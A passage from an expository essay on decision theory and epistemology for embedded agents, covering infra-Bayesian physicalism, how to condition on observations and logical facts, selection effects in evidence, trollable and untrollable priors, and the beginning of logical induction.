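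In every version, the same three people exist at the end. If OO stands for an unpleasant experience and CO and CC stand for pleasant ones, someone who would pay $600 to avoid the unpleasant experience should pay up to $100 at time 0 to skip the letters at time 1, because this lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/3. They should pay up to $299.40 to have 998 extra copies made and then deleted. Dai finds both payments pointless, because one of the three people has the unpleasant experience in any case. He does not treat the objection as decisive, because every other approach he knows of has problems too.

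Other readers questioned whether the puzzle has a single answer. One suggested that the answer depends on what copying means. If a person splits in two, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but if someone builds a clone elsewhere, you are certain to see OO, because nothing could move you into the clone's body. Another denied that such probabilities exist, arguing that all the copies are real and that there is no alternative world in which you are a different copy.

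The puzzle stipulates everything about the world, so seeing a letter tells you only who you are. If you did not know the set-up, the same method would also change your beliefs about the world. Suppose you thought the experimenters were equally likely to make one copy or 999 copies at time 1. The probability of seeing O is 1/2 if they make one copy and 1/1,000 if they make 999, so seeing it would favour a single copy by 500 to 1. SSA gives the same odds if the reference class contains everyone who remembers time 0.

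### Searching the world for one's own program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a more formal theory that doesn't use separate bridge hypotheses. They want to avoid these partly because an agent that describes the world from its own point of view may take strange theories seriously. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. "All my pixels are black" is a very short description, so adding a rule that some constant of nature doubles whenever this happens makes the agent's physics only slightly more complex. In the language of physics, a description of that particular camera would be extremely long, so the rule would start with almost no weight.

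Kosoy outlines their alternative in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent knows its own source code. It starts with a hypothesis that describes the universe from a bird's-eye view and looks for places in that universe where the code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

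Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and mathematics. It covers the physical history of the universe and the output of every program, including programs the agent has never run. The two are connected because when a computer runs a program and displays the result, what appears on the screen depends on the program's output.

To decide whether the universe runs a given program, Kosoy and Appel ask how the physical world would differ if the program's output were different. Suppose a program outputs "left" or "right". If it outputs "left", a robot ends up at the left wall with probability 0.9 and at the right wall with probability 0.1. If it outputs "right", the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The overlap between these two distributions is

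min(0.9, 0.3) + min(0.1, 0.7) = 0.4.

The probability that the universe is not running the program is therefore at most 0.4. If the output made no difference to the robot, the overlap would be 1 and there would be no reason to think the program was running. If the output fully determined where the robot went, the overlap would be 0 and the program would certainly be running.

An agent can test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room by supposing first that its own program outputs "raise the left hand" when given a red room as input, and then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the physical world would differ between the two cases under the hypothesis, then the hypothesis implies that the program runs on that input. The agent can therefore restate "I see a red room" as the absolute sentence "the universe runs this program on the input 'red room'".

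### The bridge transform

The general form of this test is the bridge transform. Let y be an assignment of outputs to all programs, and let φ be a physical history. The agent begins with a joint belief about y and φ. The transform adds a set α, which contains every assignment of outputs that the physical history leaves open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates α with 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every assignment in α, something in the physical world has computed it. If α also contains assignments in which the answer is 16 or 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

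The transform allows every belief about y, α and φ that satisfies two conditions:

1. y is always a member of α.
2. Replace each y by another assignment, using any rule you like. Discard the cases in which the new assignment is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must be compatible with the original joint belief.

The second condition means that program outputs can vary freely as long as everything the physical history reveals about them stays the same.

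This construction needs a more general representation of belief than a single probability distribution. If the agent had one distribution over program outputs and physics, the transform would imply, more or less, that every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore developed an approach they call infra-Bayesianism, which represents a belief as a set of distributions, some of which may have probabilities that add up to less than 1. The agent judges each policy by its worst case in the set. Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent be uncertain about its own program's output without assigning that output a probability.

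In this theory, which programs are running depends partly on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis includes the fact that 7 × 9 is 63, the transform always treats that fact as present in the physical world. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this dependence may be less subjective than it looks, because the agent is part of the world, so anything it has learned is recorded somewhere in it. Whether agents with different knowledge must agree about which programs are running is an open question.

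### Copies, influence and memory

Whether an agent's program runs on a given input does not depend on how many copies of the agent exist. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies is not well defined. An AI running on two servers in separate rooms might count as two copies, but it is unclear whether there are still two if the servers stand side by side, or if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. She makes the same point about computers with thicker wires, a case much like the one that divided UDASSA's supporters.

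Kosoy and Appel's agent is updateless, so it chooses a whole policy in advance and does not revise its credences when it observes something. Observations still matter, because a hypothesis affects what the agent plans to do on seeing red only if the agent's program runs on that input under that hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives hypotheses H and K equal weight, and its program runs on red with probability 0.9 under H and 0.1 under K. It wins a prize if it sees red and correctly guesses which hypothesis is true. A plan to guess H wins with probability 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45, while a plan to guess K wins with probability 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. The agent therefore plans to guess H, as would an agent that conditioned on seeing red and arrived at a credence of 0.9 in H.

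The theory must also handle copies with false memories. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible for its action after a history only if its program really ran at every earlier stage of that history. They exclude fake memories because an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. This exclusion makes the theory hard to apply to Beauty, whose drug removes a real memory.

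### Removing a restriction on preferences

The original bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it is not, because a closer look at any physical system might reveal further computations on a smaller scale. The agent's preferences must therefore obey what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. If the agent disliked extra computations, its worst case would include them whatever it did.

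Oddly, the principle implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that a selfish agent is never worse off when another copy of it is made. People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than no world at all, and Kosoy later described the principle's conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction, using mathematics by Kosoy. Its conservative bridge transform starts from the possibilities that involve as little computation as the original belief allows. An agent can then conclude that a program is not running, and care about all copies of itself instead of only the one that fares best.

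The change has a drawback. Suppose there is only one possible physical history and one program, which outputs 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about how the two are related will confidently conclude that the history does not depend on the program. If it then narrows its belief to the possibility that the output is 1, it will conclude that the program is running, which it had previously excluded. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in their original paper and expected it to interfere with learning.

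The largest gap in the theory is still that it doesn't explain how such agents learn. Researchers want to prove a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the agent does than it would have with the best policy. One proposal focuses on learning what programs output, because a mistake made while exploring the physical world may be irreversible. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the theory to quantum mechanics but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

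### What seeing red does to beliefs about the world

The robot examples show how much these approaches differ. For bridge hypotheses and Lopez's logic, the table gives the robot's credences after it sees red. For infra-Bayesian physicalism, the table gives the two worlds' relative weights when the robot decides what to do on seeing red, assuming that its choice matters equally in both.

| Approach | Weight of B against A | Weight of D against C |
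|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses, with each world's credence divided equally among its robots | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Bridge hypotheses, with equal credence for every pairing of a world and a robot | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Lopez's logic, if "my sensor sees red" becomes "some robot's sensor sees red" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism, robots with no memory | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism, robots with ten random bits of memory | 0.667 | 0.750 |

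Bridge hypotheses let indexical evidence change beliefs about the world, by an amount that depends on the prior over bridges. The two ways of setting that prior match SSA and SIA. Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives the same figures as Neal's FNC, because "my program runs on this input" functions much like "someone has these memories and experiences". Lopez's logic would also give these figures if REALIZATION converted the robot's whole experience, including its memory, into one sentence about the world.

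FNC and infra-Bayesian physicalism treat very large universes differently. FNC strongly favours a universe so large that someone in it is bound to have your memories. In such a universe, an agent's program may run on every possible input, so "my program runs on the input '2.7 K'" would be true whatever the temperature of the background radiation. Kosoy and Appel say that hypotheses like this typically have little effect on the agent's choices, since everything happens whatever the agent does. The agent can then plan mainly for universes in which a temperature reading is informative, though it has found no evidence that it lives in one. An agent that cares about each of its copies separately may still have a great deal at stake in the other universes.

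## Which sentence to condition on when learning a logical fact

Suppose a robot wants to know whether the 10^100th digit of pi is even. It cannot work this out, so it asks a far more powerful computer, and the screen in front of it shows "even". As before, let φ be the sentence "the 10^100th digit of pi is even". The robot has learned something through its camera, just like the robots that saw red, but φ has the same truth value in every world and at every centre. The robot could condition on at least four sentences. In the table, T stands for the axioms of arithmetic that the robot accepts.

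| Sentence | Kind | What the robot has to assume | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Absolute and logical | That the screen cannot be wrong | φ is certain |
| φ is provable from T | Absolute and logical | That what T proves is true | φ, as far as it trusts T |
| Some computer has output φ | Absolute and contingent | How often computers err, and how many have tried | φ is more likely, unless some computer would probably have output it anyway |
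| I have been shown φ, or Obs(φ) | Indexical and contingent | How reliable its source is, and how the source chose what to show | Whatever makes being shown φ more likely is itself more likely |

The robot can infer φ from "φ is provable from T" only if it trusts T, and T does not justify that trust. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if φ is provable from T, then φ" only when it already proves φ. If φ says that a particular digit of pi is even, the robot needs to trust only that T is consistent. A long enough calculation in T determines any digit, so if the digit were odd, T would prove that it was odd, and T would be inconsistent if it also proved φ.

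"Some computer has output φ" is weak evidence for φ when many computers have tried the calculation. Suppose each computer independently gets the parity wrong 1% of the time, and the robot's credence in φ starts at 1/2. If only one computer has tried, conditioning on this sentence raises the credence to 0.99. If 100 have tried, there is a 63% chance that at least one outputs "even" when the digit is odd, so the credence rises only to 0.61. With 1,000 computers the credence stays close to 1/2, and in a large enough universe the sentence is as useless as "someone reads 2.7 K". Obs(φ) avoids this weakness because it concerns the robot's own screen.

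### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from φ

An ideal reasoner cannot use φ as evidence. Schwarz's *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* gives the example of 23 × 17 = 391, to which such a reasoner assigns probability 1 whatever its evidence. Conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing, since P(H and φ) / P(φ) then equals P(H). If φ is false, its probability is 0, and the formula divides by zero. Conditioning on "φ is provable from T" has the same problem, because when φ is provable, that fact is also a theorem of arithmetic.

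Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show how giving every logical truth probability 1 affects decisions. Professor Moriarty has given Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers it correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look at the note. But if he gives every logical truth probability 1, he is already certain of the answer, so under the standard theory he should not bother looking.

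Switching to Obs(φ) does not help an ideal Watson. He would know the answer before reading the note, so he could learn from it only whether Moriarty had solved the problem correctly. To treat "the note says φ" as evidence for φ, Watson needs some credence in φ and some in its negation. So before choosing the evidence, we need to explain how he can have such credences without abandoning the probability rules altogether.

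### Hacking and Garber

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the rules of probability should apply to what is possible as far as a person knows, rather than to what is logically possible. A person must give probability 1 to what they know, but they may know p and "if p then q" without having inferred q. When they draw the inference or finish the calculation, they learn q much as they would learn the result of an experiment. On Hacking's account, someone who works out a digit of pi can condition on φ itself.

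Daniel Garber published his repair in 1983 in response to the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for general relativity. Let T now be a physical theory and E the known fact. If E already has probability 1, then P(T | E) = P(T), so E apparently cannot support T.

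Garber answered that Einstein had learned a new fact, namely that T entails E. He added "T entails E" to the agent's language as an atomic sentence, meaning one with no internal structure for the probability rules to examine. An agent can therefore be unsure of it, even though it is a logical truth if it is true at all. Garber imposed one constraint on such sentences:

P(T and E and "T entails E") = P(T and "T entails E").

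An agent that accepts T, and accepts that T entails E, must also accept E. Garber proved that an agent can satisfy this constraint for every T and E and still be uncertain about almost every sentence of the form "T entails E".

Suppose a physicist is certain of E and has a credence of 0.2 in T. She is also sure that T entails either E or its negation but not both, and she thinks the two are equally likely. By the constraint, T cannot be true if it entails the negation of E, so all of her credence in T falls within the 0.5 probability she gives to T entailing E. When she works out that T entails E, her credence in T rises to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

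The result depends on her being sure that T settles the matter. Without that assumption, Garber's constraint does not restrict how "T entails E" bears on T, because the constraint holds automatically when E is certain. The constraint also does very little to fix the meaning of "entails", since the equation remains true if "T entails E" is replaced with "E". Adding enough rules to fix the meaning risks reintroducing logical omniscience.

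Garber's agent is also still omniscient about "and", "or" and "not". It must recognise at once any contradiction built from them, even though finding one can take a very long calculation. Garber also explains why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, but not why physicists today still regard Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. They already know both E and that the theory entails it, so they have neither left to learn.

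### The stooge

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) discuss another device, I. J. Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who controls what information reaches the statistician. In the example of the digit of pi, the stooge knows the question but tells the agent only that he has a number between 0 and 9 in mind. Even a logically omniscient agent can give each number probability 1/10, because it does not know that the number is a digit of pi. When the stooge reveals the number, the agent conditions on his report, which is contingent.

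This preserves all the ordinary rules, but only by making an agent that has asked about the 10^100th digit of pi reason as though it had not. The agent must also ignore anything else it knows about pi, including a theorem that might help, since using the theorem would mean identifying the number.

### Several credence functions in one mind

Elga and Rayo argue that requiring a single credence function to respect every obvious logical step also requires it to respect some conclusions that are not obvious. Without any of the usual requirements, Watson may be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. We could rule this out by requiring only that his credence never fall from one sentence to another that obviously follows from it. But a long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps. If Watson's credence does not fall at any step, it cannot be lower in the last line than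 in the first, however hard the proof was to find.

One approach is to keep a single credence function and restrict how it may change over time. Elga and Rayo explore another, in which an agent has several credence functions that guide it in different circumstances. For example, someone may spell "dreamt" correctly when writing an essay but fail to think of it when a crossword asks for an English word ending in "mt". A table lists which credence function applies in each circumstance. Each function obeys the ordinary probability rules, but the possible worlds include some in which words such as "and" do not have their usual meanings. The agent can therefore be unsure whether a complicated sentence is true even if its usual meaning makes it a contradiction.

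Thinking then becomes a kind of conditioning. In their example, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

At a glance, Watson might give the sentence a credence above 1/20 and find the bet attractive. Instead he considers its parts. When he considers "S" and "not W", all his credence functions condition on "S and not W" being true exactly when both parts are. He then sees that the left half is equivalent to S. After a few more steps he has ruled out every world in which the sentence is true, and he declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat each choice of what to think about next as an ordinary decision, with its own expected benefits and drawbacks.

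Watson conditions on contingent information about how words work, rather than on the logical truth itself. This makes the account less natural for mathematics. For example, Frege wrongly believed that every concept has an extension, which seems to be a mistake about extensions, not about the word "extension". Elga and Rayo reply that what a person believes depends on the whole table, so no single credence function has to give positive probability to something impossible.

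Their simple version may still require too much. A poker player who is thinking about "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart" must immediately give "it is an ace or a heart" a credence of 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. The simple version also offers little help with the 10^100th digit of pi, which the robot cannot reach by attending to one small step after another, so it has to rely on the screen.

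### A calculator that is sometimes wrong

Suppose that one of these repairs, or some other, lets the robot give φ a credence of 1/2. Its calculator shows the correct parity 99% of the time, whichever parity that is. If the robot sees "even" and conditions on φ, its credence in φ becomes 1. If it conditions on "my calculator shows 'even'", the result is

P(φ | display) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

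Even this small gap can affect what the robot does. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays the robot $1 if the digit is even and costs it $1,000 if the digit is odd. The robot accepts at a credence of 1 but declines at 0.99, because it then expects to lose about $9.

The difference also affects what the robot can learn later. If a second calculator, equally reliable and independent, shows "odd", the robot that conditioned on the display returns to a credence of 1/2 in φ. The robot that conditioned on φ stays at 1 and must conclude that the second calculator is faulty. More calculators would not help, because conditioning never lowers a credence of 1.

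A defender of conditioning on φ can correctly say that the robot never learned φ, so φ was never its evidence. But an embedded agent is always in roughly this position. Even when the robot does the sum itself, it relies on its memory and circuits, which can fail as a calculator can. "My calculation came out even" is also an observation of a calculator's output, although this calculator is inside the robot.

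### Evidence that someone has selected

There is another reason, besides reliability, to condition on the observation. Suppose a mathematical conjecture H implies that ten very large numbers all have a certain property. Under an equally likely rival, each number has the property with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The robot learns from a source that is never wrong that case 3 holds, meaning that the third number has the property. This has probability 1 under H and 1/2 under the rival, so conditioning on it raises the robot's credence in H to 2/3.

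Now suppose the robot learned this from a helper who checks all ten cases, picks one at random from those that hold, and shows it to the robot. If none holds, he shows nothing. Under H, the chance that he shows case 3 is 1/10. Under the rival, at least one case holds with probability 1023/1024, and by symmetry he is equally likely to show any of the ten, so the chance is 1/10 × 1023/1024. The robot's credence in H should therefore be

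1 / (1 + 1023/1024) = 1024/2047, or about 0.5002.

The helper was almost certain to find a success, so finding one is almost no evidence. The robot could be justified in drawing very different conclusions if other helpers showed it the same case.

| How the helper chooses | Credence in H after he shows that case 3 holds |
|---|---|
| He picks one of the ten cases at random and shows the result, good or bad | 0.6667 |
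| He shows a random success, if there is one | 0.5002 |
| He shows a failure if there is one, and otherwise a random success | 0.9990 |

In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), Demski gives this kind of selection as the reason to update on the fact that one observed a proposition and not on the proposition itself. An agent's credence in H must equal the average of the credences it might have after looking, weighted by how likely each is:

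P(H) = P(H | Obs(E)) × P(Obs(E)) + P(H | not Obs(E)) × P(not Obs(E)).

The alternative to observing E is failing to observe E, which is different from observing that E is false. For example, the helper who shows only successes shows something with probability 2047/2048, and the agent's credence in H is then 1024/2047. Otherwise he is silent, and the agent's credence in H is 0. The average of these credences, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 1/2. The helper never shows a failure, so an agent that balanced "he shows a success" against "he shows a failure" would leave out the case where he is silent.

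A test can therefore be informative even if it can never give a negative result. Demski gives the example of checking whether he is awake. He says he almost never performs the check properly while dreaming, so completing it is good evidence that he is awake, although it can never show that he is asleep. Similarly, a search for a proof may go on without result, but a person may learn a great deal if it succeeds.

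Under this argument, a listener can still learn from a speaker who has an interest in the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can only make true statements, but he chooses which ones, and he mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The listener should estimate how good a case the speaker could have made if the conclusion were false, and update on how much better or worse the actual case is. Demski once thought that the listener should disregard such arguments and consider only why the speaker was making them. He gave this up because it would mean rejecting a valid proof whenever its author had searched only for a proof and not for a refutation.

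Evidence selected by a biased helper can still be strong. If the helper is asked for five successes among the ten numbers and produces them, the robot's credence in H rises to about 0.62, because under the rival he could have found five with probability 0.62. If he produces ten, it rises to 0.999, just as it would if the robot had checked every case itself.

A valid proof would settle a claim, but an embedded agent may miss a mistake, so its evidence is only that it found no mistake in the proof it checked. The strength of that evidence depends on how the proof was selected. Suppose the robot accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, and its credence in the claim starts at 1/2. Suppose also that the speaker would certainly have a valid proof if the claim were true, and would offer a flawed one if it were false. If he can make only one attempt and the robot accepts his proof, its credence should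 rise to 0.999. But if the claim were false and he could try out 1,000 flawed proofs on copies of the robot, he could present one that fooled them. With independent errors, he would find one with probability 0.63, so the robot's credence should rise only to 0.61.

### Yablo's argument about how a sentence is true

All these helpers conveyed the same claim, that case 3 holds. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that the usual rule neglects that such a claim can be true in several ways, and that a person who learns it is true often gets some indication of which way. He calls the facts that could make a sentence true its truthmakers.

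In Yablo's main example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and you have bet that all three land heads. You then learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. Yablo describes several ways this news could arrive, and in each, the probability that all three coins landed heads is half the probability that Al's and Betty's both did.

| How you learn that Al's or Betty's coin landed heads | Both landed heads | All three landed heads |
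|---|---|---|
| A sign announces that it is not the case that neither did | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| You see one of the two coins land heads, without knowing whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| You glimpse heads twice, and think it equally likely that you saw one coin or both | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Conditioning on "Al's or Betty's coin landed heads" gives only the figures in the top row. Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, considers what the event of learning may have put in front of you:

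P_new(H) = sum of P_new(the event showed me m) × P_old(H | the event showed me m),

where m ranges over everything that the event might have shown in making the sentence known, and counts as the whole of what it showed.

Yablo concludes that two sentences can be true in the same worlds and still justify different updates. Suppose a doctor says that your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is true in the same worlds as "your ankle is sprained", since a sprained and broken ankle is sprained. If a break was independent of a sprain and had probability 1/2, conditioning on either sentence leaves the probability of a break at 1/2. Yet the doctor's longer sentence seems to make a break more likely. If you think the doctor was equally likely to have detected only a sprain or both injuries, active conditioning averages the probability of a break in the two cases, which gives 1/2 × 1/2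 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

The obvious reply is that you should condition on everything you learned, including how you learned it. Suppose doctors say "sprained, or sprained and broken" to 60% of patients who have both injuries and to 20% of those who have only a sprain. Conditioning on "the doctor said this to me" then raises the probability of a break from 1/2 to 3/4, without a new updating rule. Yablo sees nothing definitively wrong with this reply but thinks it is too demanding, because the full description of an experience would be bafflingly complex and nobody has credences in advance about what each such description implies. He suspects that people choose the description afterwards to produce the answer they want.

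His complaint is stronger for some of his examples than for others. When you see one coin land heads, you can condition on "the coin on the left landed heads", which is simple and gives 1/2 immediately. The two glimpses are harder, because you would need a prior probability for coins looking just as these did, a few seconds apart. Active conditioning lets you start from a judgement about what you probably saw, but it gives no method for reaching that judgement.

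Yablo also discusses a case from Alexander Pruss that does not depend on ambiguous experiences. You and infinitely many other people each roll a fair die without seeing the result, and an angel reports that all but finitely many rolled six. One roll cannot change whether the number of exceptions is finite, so the report is true in the same worlds as "all but finitely many of the *others* rolled six". By Yablo's calculation, the angel's report should raise your credence that you rolled six from 1/6 to at least 1/2, while the sentence about the others, which seems to have no bearing on your roll, should leave it at 1/6. But the reported event had probability 0 beforehand, so the ordinary formula gives no answer for either sentence, and the case is weak evidence that the formula gives wrong answers elsewhere.

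Yablo's theory, in its present form, does not let different truths of arithmetic count as different evidence. It keeps an ordinary probability function, which gives them all probability 1, and it treats truthmakers that obtain in the same worlds as identical. Since all truths of arithmetic are true in the same worlds, the facts that make 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 true would be one fact. Yablo's argument supports attending to how the robot came to see "even", but it does not explain how φ could be new information.

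### Observing that one has observed

An agent can condition on Obs(φ) only if it can tell that Obs(φ) is true. The recommendation therefore seems to require that whenever an agent observes X, it also observes that it has observed X:

if Obs(X), then Obs(Obs(X)).

Demski doubts that embedded agents satisfy this. He counts an agent as observing X when its evidence rules out every world in which X is false. Suppose a robot's camera locates a coffee cup to within 1 mm, and the cup is at the 10 mm mark. The robot can rule out every position outside 9 to 11 mm, so it observes that the cup is in that range. But it can't rule out that the cup is at 10.5 mm. If the cup were there, the robot could rule out only positions outside 9.5 to 11.5 mm, so it would not observe that the cup is between 9 and 11 mm. The robot therefore observes that the cup is between 9 and 11 mm without observing that it observes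 this.

If the requirement held, any position the robot would consider possible from 11 mm would also have to be possible from 10 mm. The same would apply from 12 mm, 13 mm and so on, so the robot could not rule out any position. Demski concludes that an agent would do better to update on Obs(X) but cannot always do so.

A designer could reply that the robot should condition on the number its camera records. If the camera records exactly one number on each occasion, the possible records divide the worlds into non-overlapping groups, and the requirement holds. This works as long as the part of the robot that updates can read the record without error. That assumption is a reasonable approximation for a screen that shows either "even" or "odd", but less so for a faint sound or a half-remembered step in a proof.

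### A speaker who lists theorems

Even an agent that always knows what it has observed may be unable to calculate what follows from it. Demski proved this with a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another. The listener conditions on the fact that the speaker made each claim, as the argument about selection recommends. Demski makes four assumptions:

1. The listener gives some credence to every hypothesis on which the speaker's claims follow a computable list.
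2. The listener believes that the speaker is honest, so its credence in any sentence is at least as high as its credence that the speaker will make that claim at a given time.
3. The listener's credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
4. A computer could calculate the listener's credences.

No listener can satisfy all four. Suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A short program can do this by checking every possible proof in turn. The listener gives this hypothesis some credence at the start, and that credence eventually passes 1/2 as the claims keep matching it. Say it reaches 0.6. Every theorem appears somewhere on the list, so the listener is now at least 60% confident that the speaker will claim it at its place on the list. By the honesty assumption, the listener gives every theorem a credence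 of at least 0.6, and by the third assumption, it gives the negation of every theorem at most 0.4.

A program that could compute these credences could therefore separate the sentences that Peano arithmetic proves from those it refutes, by checking whether the listener's credence was above or below 1/2. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent. So the listener's credences cannot be computable.

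One reader asked why the listener could not be wrong about which sentences are theorems. It might be confident that the speaker was listing theorems and still give a credence of only 0.01 to a theorem the speaker had not yet claimed. Demski replied that the hypothesis that the speaker is listing theorems already implies that the speaker will claim this one at some definite time. In the Bayesian theory, an agent that accepts a hypothesis must at the same time accept what it implies about the speaker's claims.

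Another reader thought the real obstacle was that no one can have a perfect model of the speaker, and that honesty was irrelevant. Demski disagreed, because the program that lists theorems is a simple, perfect model of the speaker, and each of his assumptions is compatible with considering it. The reader then suggested that knowing why a speaker said X might require knowing everything the speaker will ever say, and Demski accepted this version of the objection.

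The result still holds if the listener slightly distrusts the speaker. Suppose the listener's credence in the list of theorems reaches 0.9, and it thinks there is at most a 5% chance that the speaker will claim any particular falsehood. Its credence in every theorem must then be at least 0.85. The listener could avoid the result by excluding the hypothesis in advance, but it could then never recognise that a speaker was listing theorems, which is quite a simple thing to do. Dropping the third assumption would let the listener be confident of both a sentence and its negation.

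The remaining option is to stop requiring a computable agent to revise its beliefs by conditioning. Logical induction does this. It lets an agent's credences in mathematical sentences improve over time without requiring them to reflect every consequence of its hypotheses at once.

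## Learning logical facts without conditioning on a sentence

No program can separate provable sentences from refutable ones, so an agent with computable credences will always overlook some consequences of its beliefs. Demski goes further in *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016), concluding that any computable probability distribution gives the fully consistent possibilities a total probability of 0. All of the agent's credence is therefore on possibilities that contain a contradiction somewhere, and new proofs keep ruling some of them out.

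If the agent learns from these proofs by conditioning on each theorem as its proof arrives, its opinions can swing back and forth forever, even if every proof is valid.

### A prover who tells only the truth

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows how a prover can control such an agent's opinions by choosing which theorems to announce. Let S be a sentence the agent is unsure about. The simplest version of the argument, due mainly to Garrabrant, has three steps:

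1. The prover finds a theorem T to which the agent gives a credence of at most 1/2, conditional on S. There must be one. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional credence above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2, and a program could use this to separate them.
2. The prover announces "if S, then T", but not T itself. The announcement is a theorem because T is.
3. The agent conditions on the announcement. This rules out the possibilities in which S is true and T is false, which make up at least half of its credence in S. It rules out none in which S is false, so the odds on S fall by at least half.

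Suppose the agent's credence in S starts at 1/2 and each announcement exactly halves the odds. Its credence falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten announcements it is 1/1025. The prover can raise the credence again by announcing theorems of the form "if S is false, then T". Ten of these bring it back to 1/2, and ten more raise it to 1024/1025. The agent's credences remain computable, so the prover never runs out of suitable theorems. If the axioms neither prove nor refute S, the swings can continue forever.

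Something similar happens in real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who learns of this implication may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

Demski shows that a prover can still manipulate an agent's beliefs about a wide range of sentences if the agent conditions on "T is provable" instead of T. These include sentences that someone will later prove or refute, so the agent can be almost certain of a falsehood in the meantime. A hostile prover may be unlikely, but Demski is more worried that an agent could mislead itself through the order in which it looks for proofs.

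### The untrollable prior

In a discussion at MIRI, someone suggested that the agent goes wrong by ignoring how the prover chooses what to show. Conditioning on Obs(φ) is also meant to take that choice into account. Sam Eisenstat devised a prior that includes a simple model of the prover, and Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

The agent imagines that nature draws a sequence of sentences at random from a distribution that gives every sentence some probability. Nature rejects any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The agent's credence in a sentence S is the probability that S appears somewhere in the sequence. When the agent sees a proof of T, it conditions on T's position in the sequence, for example, on T being the fifth sentence.

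An announcement can then affect the agent's credence in S only by changing which sentences nature may still draw. Until the announcements settle S, S and its negation could each be drawn next. If each has a 1% chance of being drawn first, the agent's credence in S stays between 0.01 and 0.99 until S is settled, whatever the prover does. Eisenstat's prior also makes the credences converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order.

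The drawback of this resistance is that the agent can never come to believe that a speaker is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, because the prior gives probability 0 to any particular infinite list of announcements. This is also how the agent avoids Demski's result about a listener who hears those theorems listed. A follow-up, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), starts from an earlier prior that draws whole programs for listing sentences, so some infinite lists have positive probability. Demski's result would again apply to a computable version that covered every computable list of announcements and still treated the speaker as honest.

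Eisenstat's agent still learns by conditioning. Logical induction learns without it, and *an untrollable mathematician illustrated*, a cartoon account of Eisenstat's prior, says that logical induction is still the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

### Credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* treats an agent's credences as prices in a market. It works as follows:

1. A deductive process produces a list of proved sentences, which is finite on any given day and grows over time. On day n, for example, it might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
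2. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent's credence in a sentence is 0.40, anyone may buy or sell a share in it for 40 cents.
3. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, depending on past and present prices. Its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so a tiny price change cannot make it switch abruptly from buying to selling.
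4. Each day, one values the trader's cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the list so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.
5. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

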